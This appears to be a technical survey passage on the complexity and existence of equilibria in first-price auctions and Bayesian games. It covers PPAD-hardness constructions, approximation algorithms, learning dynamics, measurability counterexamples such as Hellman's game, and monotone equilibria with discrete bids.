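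The hardness proofs encode circuits as auctions. To study whether a pure equilibrium exists under subjective priors, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2024) start from a logical circuit and ask whether some input makes its output true. Each signal in the circuit is represented by a bidder with one pure strategy for "true" and another for "false". The bidder for a gate's output believes that only the bidders for the gate's inputs can have a positive value, so only their strategies affect the output bidder's best response. Because priors are subjective, the input bidders can ignore the output bidder. Two extra bidders cannot both be choosing best responses unless the bidder for the circuit's output plays "true". The auction therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when some input makes the circuit's output true. The result also holds for approximate pure equilibria with a margin below 1/180, if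 values and bids lie between 0 and 1.

Such one-way influence is harder to arrange with a common prior, because if two bidders can have positive values at the same time, each must take the other into account. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2025) solve this by putting the gates in layers. The combinations of values that represent a gate become much less likely from one layer to the next, so a bidder who is the output of one gate and an input of the next responds almost entirely to the first.

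### An auction that computes "not"

Layers do not work for mixed equilibria, because the circuits in PPAD-hardness proofs can contain loops, and a gate in a loop would have to be in a layer below itself. Each variable in these circuits is a number between 0 and 1. A SUM gate adds two numbers and caps the sum at 1, and a NOT gate turns $u$ into $1 - u$. Three NOT gates in a ring cannot be satisfied using only 0s and 1s, but setting every variable to ½ satisfies them. Finding numbers that approximately satisfy all the gates of such a circuit is PPAD-hard.

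Chen and colleagues first encode the circuit in a game with known values. Every bidder bids 0 or 1, and a lottery then draws a small group of them for a first-price auction. The probability $p(x)$ that bidder $x$ bids 1 represents a variable.

A NOT gate has an input bidder $x$ with value 2, an output bidder $y$ with value 4 and a helper $h$ with value 3. It also has two bidders with value ½, who always bid 0 because no one may bid above their value. The weights in the table show the relative frequency with which the lottery draws each group. The other two columns show the helper's and the output bidder's gains from bidding 1 instead of 0, multiplied by the weight.

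| Group | Weight | Helper's gain | Output bidder's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$, $h$ | 2 | $1 + p(x)$ | – |
| $y$, $h$ | 8 | $4 + 4p(y)$ | $8 + 4p(h)$ |
| $y$, $h$ and the two who bid 0 | 12 | $15 - 3p(y)$ | $24 - 6p(h)$ |
| $h$ alone | 21 | $-21$ | – |
| $y$ alone | 31 | – | $-31$ |
| **Total** | | $p(x) + p(y) - 1$ | $1 - 2p(h)$ |

The first row shows how the calculation works. Against $x$, a bid of 1 gives the helper 2 if $x$ bids 0 and 1 if $x$ also bids 1, for an average of $2 - p(x)$. A bid of 0 gives 3/2 if $x$ also bids 0 and 0 if $x$ bids 1, for an average of $\tfrac32(1 - p(x))$. The difference is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 p(x)$, and multiplying by the weight of 2 gives $1 + p(x)$.

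The totals imply that $p(y) = 1 - p(x)$ in equilibrium. If $p(y)$ were larger, the helper would always bid 1. The output bidder would then lose by bidding 1, so it would always bid 0, making $p(y)$ zero, which cannot be larger than $1 - p(x)$. If $p(y)$ were smaller, the helper would always bid 0 and the output bidder would always bid 1, making $p(y)$ one, which cannot be smaller than $1 - p(x)$.

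The gate also affects its input bidder, who gains $p(h)$ by bidding 1 in the auction against the helper. This incentive could interfere with the gate that is supposed to determine $p(x)$. Chen and colleagues therefore represent each variable by two bidders, an output bidder $y$ and an input bidder $x$, and link them with a copying gadget that has its own helper. The gadget's auctions give $y$ no reason to prefer either bid. The helper gains $80(p(y) - p(x))$ by bidding 1, and $x$ gains $80(p(h) - \tfrac12)$. If $p(x)$ is too low, the helper bids 1 and $x$ gains 40 by doing the same. The other gates can change this gain by at most 20, so they cannot stop $x$ from copying $y$.

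The last step turns the lottery over groups into a common prior. For each group, the prior contains a combination of values in which only the group's members have a positive value. Everyone else bids 0, but they would share the object if all the members bid 0 too. Chen and colleagues therefore raise the members' values and bids by 1 and add 50 bidders whose value is always 0. A member who bids 0 now wins so rarely that a higher bid is better. Dividing all values and bids by 5 turns the possible bids of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1/5 and 2/5. The language model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol helped to design the gadgets, especially the weights.

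The result holds for a fixed but very small margin of approximation. If no bidder in the game with known values can gain more than $\eta$, relative to the total weight of that bidder's auctions, the proof guarantees only that each gate is accurate to within $6{,}000\,\eta$. Moving to a common prior divides the margin by a further 605. With values between 0 and 1, the proof therefore covers only margins below about 0.0000003 and does not rule out an efficient method for coarser approximations.

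### Efficient methods for symmetric auctions

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2024) prove that if all values are drawn independently from the same distribution, a discrete auction has an equilibrium in which all bidders use the same monotone mixed strategy. They also give a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which is efficient for any fixed margin $\varepsilon$, though its running time may grow very quickly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

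The scheme first reduces the number of bids by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ equal intervals and keeping one bid from each. The lemma as stated keeps the lowest bid in each interval, but this choice can fail. Suppose two bidders both have value 1 and can bid 0, 0.01 or 1. With ten intervals, only 0 and 1 remain, and it is an equilibrium for both to bid 0. But in the original auction, a bid of 0.01 would raise a bidder's payoff from 0.5 to 0.99. The argument works if we keep 0 and the highest bid in each interval. A bidder who would prefer a removed bid can then use the next remaining bid above it, which is at most $1/M$ higher and wins at least as often. If that higher bid exceeds the bidder's value, the removed bid could have gained at most $1/M$.

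The scheme then tries every pattern of which values use which bids and solves a system of polynomial inequalities for each. With $n$ bidders, $k$ values and $m$ remaining bids, the bound on the running time contains $(nkm)^{m^2}$. A margin of 0.1 requires about 20 bids, which makes the exponent 400, so the method is impractical despite being efficient in theory. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2025) extend approximation schemes to symmetric affiliated values and to auctions with a fixed number of bidders.

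*Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a much faster method for auctions where bidders draw their values from a common continuous distribution and choose from finitely many bids. The method searches for a single number, the equilibrium payoff $U$ of a bidder with the highest possible value.

For example, suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and can bid 0, 0.2 or 0.4. They bid 0 up to some value $s$, 0.2 from $s$ to $t$, and 0.4 above $t$. A bid of 0.4 wins with probability $(1 + t)/2$, so a bidder with value 1 has a payoff of

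$$U = 0.6 \times \frac{1 + t}{2}.$$

A guess for $U$ therefore determines $t$. A bidder with value $t$ must be indifferent between bidding 0.2 and 0.4, which determines $s$. A bidder with value $s$ must be indifferent between bidding 0 and 0.2, which determines the value at which bids of 0 would have to begin. In equilibrium, that value is 0.

| Guess for $U$ | $t$ | $s$ | Bids of 0 begin at |
|---|---|---|---|
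| 0.48 | 0.600 | 0.200 | −0.200 |
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.286 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 0.733 | 0.350 | 0.114 |

The first guess is too low, the last is too high, and 0.50 is exactly right. The general algorithm finds $U$ by binary search. It also has rules for bids that nobody uses. Its running time is polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy. Since discrete values can be approximated by continuous ones, it should also work for auctions with discrete values.

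Any hardness for independent values with a common prior must therefore come from differences between the bidders. Chen and colleagues still described this general case as "wide open" in October 2026. They report that, for continuous values, Xi Chen and Binghui Peng had earlier proved PPAD-hardness under an unusual tie-breaking rule and given an approximation scheme for the uniform rule. The scheme measures gains ex ante, so an unlikely type could still gain a lot by deviating. Neither result establishes how hard it is to find a highly accurate equilibrium under the uniform rule.

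### Correlated equilibria

A correlated equilibrium is a weaker kind of equilibrium that is always easy to compute. A mediator draws a bid for every agent in the agent form from a joint distribution and privately recommends to each agent its own bid. No agent can gain by bidding differently from its recommendation. Every mixed equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent.

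A correlated equilibrium does not require agents to choose independently, so its conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint distribution, whereas those for a mixed equilibrium involve products of different agents' probabilities. The joint distribution may cover $m^{nk}$ profiles, too many to list, but a method by Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden avoids listing them if expected payoffs are easy to compute. The calculation for ties gives those payoffs, so Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2024) conclude that a correlated equilibrium of any discrete first-price auction in their model can be found in polynomial time. Bidders without a mediator may have no way to coordinate on it.

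### Learning an equilibrium

Learning algorithms often find auction equilibria quickly. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2023), in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, replace continuous values and bids with grids and repeatedly adjust each bidder's strategy toward higher payoffs. In standard symmetric auctions, this method comes close to the known equilibrium within seconds. If it settles on a pure strategy, that strategy is an equilibrium of the auction on the grid, up to a small error. However, it is not guaranteed to settle in general, and similar methods cycle in matching pennies.

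A partial explanation comes from Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, may bid any amount, and both bid a fraction $c$ of their value. If each type moves its bid in the direction that raises its payoff, $c$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{1}{c} - 2.$$

The fraction rises if it is below ½ and falls if it is above, so it converges to the equilibrium at ½. The general theorem covers any number of bidders and many other distributions and starting strategies. With two bidders, the distance to equilibrium shrinks exponentially. With $n \ge 3$ bidders, the guaranteed bound on the distance shrinks with time $t$ as $t^{-1/(n-2)}$, so with ten bidders, halving the bound takes 256 times as long. The proof requires all bidders to share one strategy throughout.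 It is still an open question whether they converge when they learn independently.

In a discrete auction, standard learning theory guarantees only that average play approaches a large set of outcomes, some of them far from equilibrium. Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues define a smaller set in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026), which excludes outcomes inconsistent with gradient learning. In many of the auctions they tested, this set shrinks toward the equilibrium of the continuous auction as the discretization becomes finer.

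Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, prove that when bidders know each other's values, the long-run average revenue is at least the second-highest value minus two bid steps if the two bidders with the highest values use gradient learning. They interpret the hardness results as evidence that such learning should converge slowly, if at all, in the corresponding auctions with private values. Their interpretation is compatible with the successes in symmetric auctions, because the PPAD-hardness proofs use many bidders with carefully chosen differences in their values or beliefs.

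## Games with infinitely many types: one theorem and two counterexamples

If a bidder's value can be any number between 0 and 1, the agent form has a separate player for each of those numbers, so Nash's theorem does not cover it. A second difficulty is that payoffs can jump at ties. To treat the two difficulties separately, we assume for now that each player has finitely many actions or that payoffs are continuous in the actions.

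A Bayesian game with infinitely many states always has a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if the states are countable, meaning that we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. A state is a full description of everyone's types. Hellman and Levy (2021), in *Equilibria existence in Bayesian games*, credit Robert Simon with this result. With a continuum of types, the choices of different types must also combine into a strategy that gives each action a well-defined probability. Suppose a rival's type is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rival bids high for the types in some set $S$. The probability of a high bid is the total length of $S$. But some sets cannot be assigned a length, and if $S$ is one of them, a player facing this rival has no expected payoff to maximize.

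To construct a set with no length, bend the interval into a circle of length 1 and choose an irrational number $c$. Put two points in the same group if repeated rotation by $c$, forward or backward, moves one to the other. Then pick one point from every group. Rotating this set by every whole-number multiple of $c$ gives infinitely many copies that do not overlap and together cover the circle. If the set had a length, every copy would have the same length and these lengths would add up to 1, which is impossible because infinitely many equal lengths can only add up to zero or infinity.

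A strategy is measurable if every action has a well-defined probability over any set of types that itself has one. In the agent form, every agent could be choosing a best response while their choices together form a non-measurable strategy. This can cause a problem even if each type cares about only a few types of the other players. In their earlier work on games with a continuum of states, Hellman and Levy point out that we could add a player whose payoff is an average over all the others' types. If the original game has only non-measurable equilibria, the enlarged game has no equilibrium.

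### Glicksberg's theorem

*A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) proves that a game with finitely many players has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if each player's set of pure strategies is compact and all payoffs are continuous. In a compact set of numbers or of points in space, every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set.

For example, suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. The first loses the squared distance between the numbers, and the second wins it. There is no pure equilibrium, because the first player's best reply is to match the second's number, while the second's best reply is always at least ½ away from the first's. In a mixed equilibrium, the first player chooses ½ and the second chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first player can't do better because the average squared distance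 from 0 and 1 is smallest at ½, and the second can't do better because no number is farther from ½ than 0 and 1 are.

A mixed strategy is now a probability distribution over infinitely many choices, so the set of profiles has infinitely many dimensions. Glicksberg extends Kakutani's theorem to such sets by approximation. Because the set is compact, for any margin of error there are finitely many points such that every point of the set is within the margin of one of them. The weighted averages of these points form a finite-dimensional set, where Kakutani's theorem gives a point $z$ within the margin of its own set $\Phi(z)$. As the margin shrinks, the points $z$ accumulate around a limit, which belongs to its own set because the graph of $\Phi$ is closed. The rest follows Nash's 1950 proof.

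In a Bayesian game with a continuum of types, the set of plans from types to actions is usually not compact. Suppose a player's type is uniform between 0 and 1. Under plan $n$, the player shows heads if the $n$th binary digit of the type is 0 and tails if it is 1. Any two of these plans differ for half of all types, so no subsequence converges to a plan. Under a looser notion of convergence, the plans converge to showing heads with probability ½ at every type, but payoffs may not be continuous under that notion. *Equilibrium Existence in Games With a Concave Bayesian Potential* (Einy and Haimanko, 2020) describes this as a tension between continuity and compactness.

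### Milgrom and Weber's theorem

Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, found conditions under which the looser notion works. Let each player have a compact set of actions. An equilibrium exists if

- payoffs are continuous in the actions, whatever the types, and
- the prior has a density relative to the product of its marginals.

The marginal $P_i$ is the distribution of player $i$'s type alone, and the product of the marginals is what the prior would be if the types were independent. The second condition, absolute continuity of information, requires a function $f$ such that every event $E$ has prior probability

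$$P(E) = \int_E f(t_1, \dots, t_n)\, dP_1(t_1) \cdots dP_n(t_n).$$

Any event that would have probability zero under independent draws must therefore also have probability zero under the prior.

If types are independent, $f$ equals 1. In the earlier example of two bidders with correlated low and high values, independent draws would give each combination a probability of 0.25. The actual probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, so $f$ is 1.6 when the values are equal and 0.4 when they differ. The condition also holds whenever types have an ordinary joint density or each player has only countably many types. Hellman and Levy give the example of players who learn only that a number lies in some interval with rational endpoints. There are countably many such intervals, so an equilibrium exists even though the number can take a continuum of values.

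The proof replaces plans with distributional strategies. Such a strategy is a joint distribution $\sigma_i$ over player $i$'s types and actions whose marginal on types is $P_i$. Plan $n$ corresponds to drawing a type uniformly and pairing it with the action determined by the type's $n$th digit.

*The strategies form a compact convex set.* The set is convex because an average of two joint distributions that agree with $P_i$ also agrees with $P_i$. A sequence of joint distributions converges here if the average of every bounded continuous function of type and action converges. Since the actions come from a compact set and the distribution of types is fixed, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is one compact set of type-action pairs that has probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ under every strategy. Every sequence therefore has a convergent subsequence, and its limit still agrees with $P_i$.

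*Payoffs are continuous.* The density makes it possible to write player $i$'s expected payoff as

$$U_i(\sigma) = \int u_i(a, t)\, f(t)\; d\sigma_1(t_1, a_1) \cdots d\sigma_n(t_n, a_n).$$

In this formula the players draw their types and actions independently, and all the correlation between types is in the factor $f$. If $u_i f$ were a bounded continuous function of types and actions, the expected payoff would be continuous by the definition of convergence. In general, $u_i f$ may jump as types vary, but for any margin, some bounded continuous function $g$ approximates it with an average error below that margin. The error is averaged over types, and every strategy has the same distribution of types, so the same $g$ works for all strategies. The expected payoff is therefore a uniform limit of continuous functions, so it is continuous.

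*A fixed point exists.* The expected payoff is also linear in each player's own distributional strategy, so best responses meet Kakutani's conditions for the same reasons as in Nash's 1950 proof. Glicksberg's version of Kakutani's theorem then gives a profile of distributional strategies that are best responses to each other.

Finally, each joint distribution determines a mixture of actions for almost every type, so it defines a strategy in the usual sense. The equilibrium is ex ante, so types in a set of probability zero may have profitable deviations. *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information* (Balder, 1988) improves the theorem and states it directly for strategies that assign a mixture of actions to each type.

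### Two players who see the same number

Suppose two players observe the same number, drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. Their types always lie on the diagonal of the unit square, so the diagonal has prior probability 1. Under independent uniform draws, its probability is zero, because for any $k$ we can cover it with $k$ squares of side $1/k$, whose total area is $1/k$. Any density $f$ therefore integrates to zero over the diagonal, so no density can produce this prior.

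The digit plans show how the proof breaks down. If both players use plan $n$, they always show the same side of the coin. In the limit, they randomize independently and match only half the time. A player who gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise therefore has an expected payoff of 1 for every $n$ but ½ in the limit. If the two types instead had a joint density, their $n$th digits would become nearly independent as $n$ grew, so the expected payoff would approach ½, its value in the limit.

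The density condition is sufficient but not necessary. When all players see the same number, each value of that number gives an ordinary game, and we can choose an equilibrium of each game in a measurable way. Jacobovic and Solan (2024), in *Bayesian games with nested information*, credit Stinchcombe and White with an existence theorem for players who all have the same information.

Some payoffs guarantee an equilibrium under any information. Einy and Haimanko cite earlier results for two-player zero-sum games with payoffs continuous in each action separately. Their own theorem covers games with a concave potential. A potential is a function that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. Suppose two firms sell quantities $a_1$ and $a_2$ at the price $A - a_1 - a_2$, where each firm has some private information about $A$ and production is free.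 The function

$$A(a_1 + a_2) - a_1^2 - a_2^2 - a_1 a_2$$

is a potential for their profits. Any pair of strategies that maximizes its expected value is therefore a pure equilibrium, so it is enough to show that a maximum exists. Concavity helps because replacing a rapidly alternating plan with its average cannot lower the expected potential.

### Simon's game and Hellman's game

For general payoffs, some condition on information is necessary. *Games of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, and the Measurability of Equilibria* (Simon, 2003) describes a three-player game whose states are sequences of 0s and 1s, infinite in both directions. Each type considers only finitely many states possible. The game has equilibria, but none is measurable. According to *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, Simon later reported that the game does have measurable approximate equilibria for every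 positive margin.

That paper, published by Ziv Hellman in 2014, gives a two-player game without even approximate equilibria in measurable strategies. Friedenberg and Meier later modified the game, and Kojevnikov and Song (2026), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games Without Common Priors*, describe the modified version. Each player chooses L or M. In one payoff table both players want to match, and in the other they want to differ:

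| | Match: L | Match: M | Differ: L | Differ: M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 6, 7 |
| **M** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 7, 6 | 4, 4 |

A type is an infinite sequence $(x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$ whose entries are each −1 or 1. A player of this type is certain that $x_0$ determines the table, with −1 for "match" and 1 for "differ", and that the opponent has the type $(x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots)$. An opponent of that type is certain that $x_1$ determines the table and that the first player has the type $(x_2, x_3, x_4, \dots)$. These beliefs usually contradict each other. Hellman's original players, by contrast, have a common prior.

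Let $q$ be the probability that the next type plays L. In the matching table, L yields $2 + q$ and M yields $3 - q$, so L is better if $q$ is above 1/2. In the other table, L yields $6 - 2q$ and M yields $4 + 3q$, so L is better if $q$ is below 2/5.

Now suppose there is a measurable equilibrium. We measure a set of types by its probability when we draw each entry of a sequence with a fair coin. The players' beliefs do not come from this distribution.

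*Almost no type mixes.* A type with $x_0 = -1$ can mix only if the next type plays L with probability exactly 1/2, and a type with $x_0 = 1$ can mix only if that probability is exactly 2/5. In either case, the next type mixes too. The types $(-1, x_1, x_2, \dots)$ and $(1, x_1, x_2, \dots)$ have the same next type, which cannot play L with both probabilities, so at most one of the two can mix. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the fractions of each player's types that mix, then $m_1 \le m_2/2$ and $m_2 \le m_1/2$, so both are zero.

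*The actions form a chain.* Write $s_i = 1$ if a type of player $i$ plays L and $s_i = -1$ if it plays M. Copying the next type when $x_0 = -1$ and doing the opposite when $x_0 = 1$ means that

$$s_1(x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = -x_0\, s_2(x_1, x_2, \dots) = x_0 x_1\, s_1(x_2, x_3, \dots),$$

and so on for as many steps as we like.

*Changing any one entry reverses the action.* After $k + 1$ steps along the chain, $x_k$ appears once as a factor, and the remaining sequence starts at $x_{k+1}$. Changing the sign of $x_k$ does not affect that sequence, so the whole expression changes sign.

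*No measurable strategy does this.* If a strategy is measurable, we can predict its action from finitely many entries with an error rate as low as we like. But however many entries we know, the next one is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and changing it reverses the action. L and M are therefore still equally likely, so any prediction is wrong half the time, which contradicts measurability.

The argument also rules out approximate equilibria. Suppose no type can gain more than 0.01 by deviating. If one action's payoff is at least 0.1 higher than the other's, a type can play the worse action with probability at most 0.1. A type can therefore play each action with probability above 0.1 only if $q$ is between 0.45 and 0.55 in the matching table, or between 0.38 and 0.42 in the other one. These ranges do not overlap, and a next type whose $q$ is in either range also plays each action with probability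 above 0.1. So, as before, almost no types mix this much. The rest play one action with probability at least 0.9, and rounding their strategies to that action gives the same impossible chain.

Non-measurable equilibria exist. Two types belong to the same group if a chain of beliefs connects them. If the sequences in a group never become repetitive, we can choose one type, let it play L and work out the action of every other type in the group from the chain. Groups whose sequences do become repetitive may need mixed strategies, but each contains only countably many types and also has an equilibrium. The non-measurability comes from choosing one type in each of uncountably many groups, as in the construction on the circle.

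The game also violates absolute continuity. Each type is certain that it faces one particular opposing type, and this opposing type takes uncountably many values across types. No single probability distribution can give positive probability to all of them.

However, an approximate equilibrium is easy to construct if we average the gains from deviating over all types. Every type that begins with ten entries of −1 plays L. For any other type, we find the first run of ten such entries in its sequence and work backward along the chain from there to determine its action. Almost every sequence contains such a run, so this strategy is measurable. Only types that begin with the run can gain by deviating. They make up 1/1,024 of all types and can each gain at most 1, so the average gain is below 0.001.

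According to Hellman and Levy's 2021 paper, Hellman's original game likewise has approximate ex ante equilibria for every margin, but no approximate interim ones. By contrast, Simon and Tomkowicz's *A Bayesian game without ϵ-equilibria* (2018) gives a three-player example with no approximate equilibrium in measurable strategies. Hellman and Levy describe this game as lacking even approximate ex ante equilibria.

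### When separate equilibria fit together

Hellman and Levy's earlier paper characterizes the information structures that guarantee a measurable equilibrium when each type considers only countably many states possible. They assume that there are finitely many actions, that payoffs are bounded, and that no player ever gives the true state probability zero. Two states belong to the same component if a chain of states connects them and, at each step, some player cannot tell one state from the next. Each component is countable, so the game restricted to it has an equilibrium. The question is whether we can choose an equilibrium for every component so that the choices form a measurable strategy.

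The condition is that the common knowledge σ-algebra is separable. This σ-algebra consists of the measurable events that are unions of whole components. It is separable if some countable list of its events generates all the others. In this setting, it is separable if and only if some measurable set contains exactly one state from each component.

If the condition holds, a measurable equilibrium exists for any payoffs. The proof numbers the states in each component, starting from the selected state. Every component then becomes a game on the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a single measurable rule selects an equilibrium for every such game. If the condition fails, some choice of payoffs and of beliefs with the same common knowledge σ-algebra gives a game without even an approximate measurable equilibrium. Hellman and Levy prove this by embedding Hellman's game.

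In one of their examples, the state is a real number $\omega$. One player learns $|\omega|$ and the other learns $|\omega + 1|$. The first cannot distinguish $\omega$ from $-\omega$, and the second cannot distinguish $\omega$ from $-\omega - 2$. Applying both reflections moves $\omega$ by 2, so its component consists of the numbers $\omega + 2n$ and $-\omega + 2n$ for all whole numbers $n$. The interval from 0 to 1 contains exactly one number from each component, so a measurable equilibrium exists. (Hellman and Levy give the shift as 1 and the interval as 0 to ½, but this slip does not affect their conclusion.)

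Another example is not separable. Each player always considers two states possible and equally likely, and four steps from one state to another amount to rotating a point on a circle by an irrational amount. The players have a common prior that is uniform over the states. But no component has a common prior of its own, because such a prior would have to give the same probability to infinitely many states.

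With finitely many types, players with a common prior never agree on a bet that both expect to win. Here, they can agree on one within a single component, which is a line of states without end in either direction. Let the winner alternate from each state to the next, with stakes …, ¼, ½, 1, 1½, 1¾, … that rise toward 2. Each player considers two neighboring states possible, and we can arrange the bet so that the player always wins the larger of the two stakes. Both players therefore expect to gain in every state of the component. But no measurable rule chooses where to put the stake of 1 on every line, so these bets do not combine into one measurable bet over all states.

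### Nested information

Jacobovic and Solan prove that approximate equilibria exist for every positive margin if information is nested, meaning that Player 1 knows everything Player 2 knows, Player 2 knows everything Player 3 knows, and so on. Information is also nested when everyone sees the same number, so the theorem covers games that Milgrom and Weber's does not.

Chains of beliefs are short when information is nested. Player 1 already knows what Player 2 believes, so Player 2's beliefs about Player 1's beliefs about Player 2's beliefs add nothing new. Suppose there are finitely many actions and finitely many possible payoff tables. The proof rounds Player 1's beliefs about the table to a finite grid, then rounds Player 2's beliefs about the table and about Player 1's rounded beliefs, and continues through all the players. Each player now has finitely many types, so Nash's theorem gives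 an equilibrium of the agent form.

In the original game, almost no type can gain more than $\delta M |A|$ by deviating from this equilibrium, where $\delta$ is the rounding error, $M$ is the largest payoff in absolute value and $|A|$ is the number of action profiles. If payoffs are at most 7 in absolute value and each of two players has two actions, limiting this bound to 0.01 requires a rounding error of at most about 0.00036. If actions form a compact set and payoffs are continuous, the theorem guarantees only an approximate ex ante equilibrium.

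Whether an exact equilibrium always exists is an open problem. Jacobovic and Solan report that it is open even when two players see a number between 0 and 1, a third sees nothing, all three have finitely many actions, and payoffs are continuous in the number. Taking the limit of better and better approximate equilibria does not settle the question, because the first two players' actions may remain correlated in the limit, as happens when both follow the same digit plans.

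### Infinitely many types without a common prior

Milgrom and Weber state their density condition in terms of a common prior. Kojevnikov and Song replace it with a condition on each type's beliefs. There must be a distribution $\nu_i$ for each player $i$'s type, and one for any unknown facts that affect payoffs, such that every type's belief has a density relative to the product of the distributions for the other players' types and those facts.

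Suppose a player of type $t_i$ thinks the rival's type is normally distributed with mean $t_i/2$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. Kojevnikov and Song show that two players with such beliefs have a common prior only if their variances are equal. The new condition holds whether or not they are equal, because every normal distribution has a density relative to the standard normal distribution.

The proof constructs a substitute game in which a lottery draws the types independently from the distributions $\nu_i$. To compensate for the change in probabilities, the proof multiplies each player's payoff by the density of that player's belief. In the earlier example, the high type of traveller thinks the inspector is idle with probability 0.8 and busy with probability 0.2. The substitute game can give each type of inspector probability ½. The high type's payoffs are then multiplied by 1.6 against the idle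 inspector and by 0.4 against the busy one. Since ½ × 1.6 = 0.8 and ½ × 0.4 = 0.2, the high type has the same expected payoffs as before.

The substitute game has a common prior with independent types, so Balder's theorem gives an equilibrium if payoffs are continuous in the actions. A set of types with probability zero under $\nu_i$ may still have profitable deviations there. We switch each of these types to a best response, chosen measurably. This does not affect anyone else's expected payoff, because every type of every other player also gives this set probability zero. Every type now plays a best response, so the strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the original game.

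## A first-price auction with continuous values and a grid of bids

Suppose values can be any amount in an interval, but bids must still be multiples of a fixed step, such as one cent. If there are finitely many bids and the prior has a density, Milgrom and Weber's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, but it may be mixed. Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, found a condition under which there is also a pure equilibrium in monotone strategies.

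Her single crossing condition concerns a player whose opponents all use monotone strategies. Take any two actions of this player, a low one and a high one, and any two types. The condition requires that

- if the high action is at least as good as the low one for the lower type, it is also at least as good for the higher type, and
- if the high action is strictly better for the lower type, it is also strictly better for the higher type.

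The player then has a monotone best response. If every type chooses the highest of its best actions, the first part ensures that a higher type never chooses a lower action.

A first-price auction with independent private values meets the condition. Let $H(b)$ be the chance of winning with a bid of $b$. A bidder with value $v$ who raises the bid from $b$ to $b'$ changes the expected payoff by

$$(v - b')H(b') - (v - b)H(b) = v\,[H(b') - H(b)] - [b'H(b') - bH(b)].$$

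The higher bid wins at least as often, so this difference never falls as $v$ rises.

With finitely many bids, a monotone strategy is a step function, and a list of the values at which the bid rises describes it completely. If the bids are 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1, the list has eight numbers between 0 and 1 in increasing order, possibly with repeats. The bid exactly at a step doesn't matter, because any single value has probability zero.

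### Two bidders with uniform values

Let two bidders have independent values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and let bids be multiples of $d$. We look for an equilibrium in which both bidders use the same step function from values to bids. Let $a(k)$ be the value at which the bid rises to $kd$, with $a(0) = 0$.

A bid of $kd$ beats a rival whose value is below $a(k)$ and ties with a rival whose value is between $a(k)$ and $a(k+1)$. Counting ties as half, the chance of winning is $[a(k) + a(k+1)]/2$. A bidder with value $a(k)$ must be indifferent between $(k-1)d$ and $kd$, so

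$$[a(k) - (k-1)d]\,\frac{a(k-1) + a(k)}{2} = [a(k) - kd]\,\frac{a(k) + a(k+1)}{2}.$$

If we double both sides, multiply out and cancel $a(k)^2$, we get

$$a(k-1)a(k) - (k-1)d\,[a(k-1) + a(k)] = a(k)a(k+1) - kd\,[a(k) + a(k+1)].$$

The right side is the left side with $k$ in place of $k-1$, so the expression has the same value at every step. At the first step it is zero, because $a(0) = 0$. It is therefore always zero, and dividing by $kd\,a(k)a(k+1)$ gives

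$$\frac{1}{a(k)} + \frac{1}{a(k+1)} = \frac{1}{kd} \quad \text{for } k \ge 1.$$

We still need to know where the staircase ends. If $Kd$ is the highest bid in use, then $a(K+1) = 1$, and the formula gives $a(K) = Kd/(1 - Kd)$. This is at most 1 only if $Kd$ is at most ½. A bidder with value 1 then has an expected payoff of

$$(1 - Kd)\,\frac{a(K) + 1}{2} = \frac12.$$

Bidding one step higher would win for certain and give a payoff of $1 - (K+1)d$, which is more than ½ unless $(K+1)d$ is at least ½. So the staircase ends at the highest bid that does not exceed ½.

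For $d = 1/8$, we can set $a(4) = 1$ and work downward to get $1/a(3) = 8/3 - 1 = 5/3$, $1/a(2) = 4 - 5/3 = 7/3$, and $1/a(1) = 8 - 7/3 = 17/3$.

| Bid | Values that use it | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3/17 | 0.088 |
| 1/8 | 3/17 to 3/7 | 0.303 |
| 2/8 | 3/7 to 3/5 | 0.514 |
| 3/8 | 3/5 to 1 | 0.800 |

A bid of 4/8 is optimal only for a bidder with value exactly 1, who is indifferent between it and 3/8. Similarly, a bidder with value 3/7 is indifferent between 1/8 and 2/8. A bid of 1/8 wins with probability 36/119 and gains 17/56 if it wins, so its expected gain is 9/98. A bid of 2/8 wins with probability 18/35 and gains 5/28 if it wins, which gives the same expected gain. By single crossing, bidders with values above 3/7 prefer 2/8 to 1/8, and those with values below it prefer 1/8.

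The same formula gives the steps at 2/7 and 2/3 that we found by trial for bids of 0, 0.2 and 0.4.

As $d$ shrinks, the staircase approaches the rule of bidding half one's value. The steps increase, so $1/a(k)$ is at least $1/a(k+1)$. Their average is $1/(2kd)$, which must lie between them, and therefore

$$a(k) \le 2kd \le a(k+1).$$

A bidder with value $2kd$ thus bids exactly half of it. Anyone else who bids $kd$ has a value between $2(k-1)d$ and $2(k+1)d$, so the bid is within $d$ of half the value.

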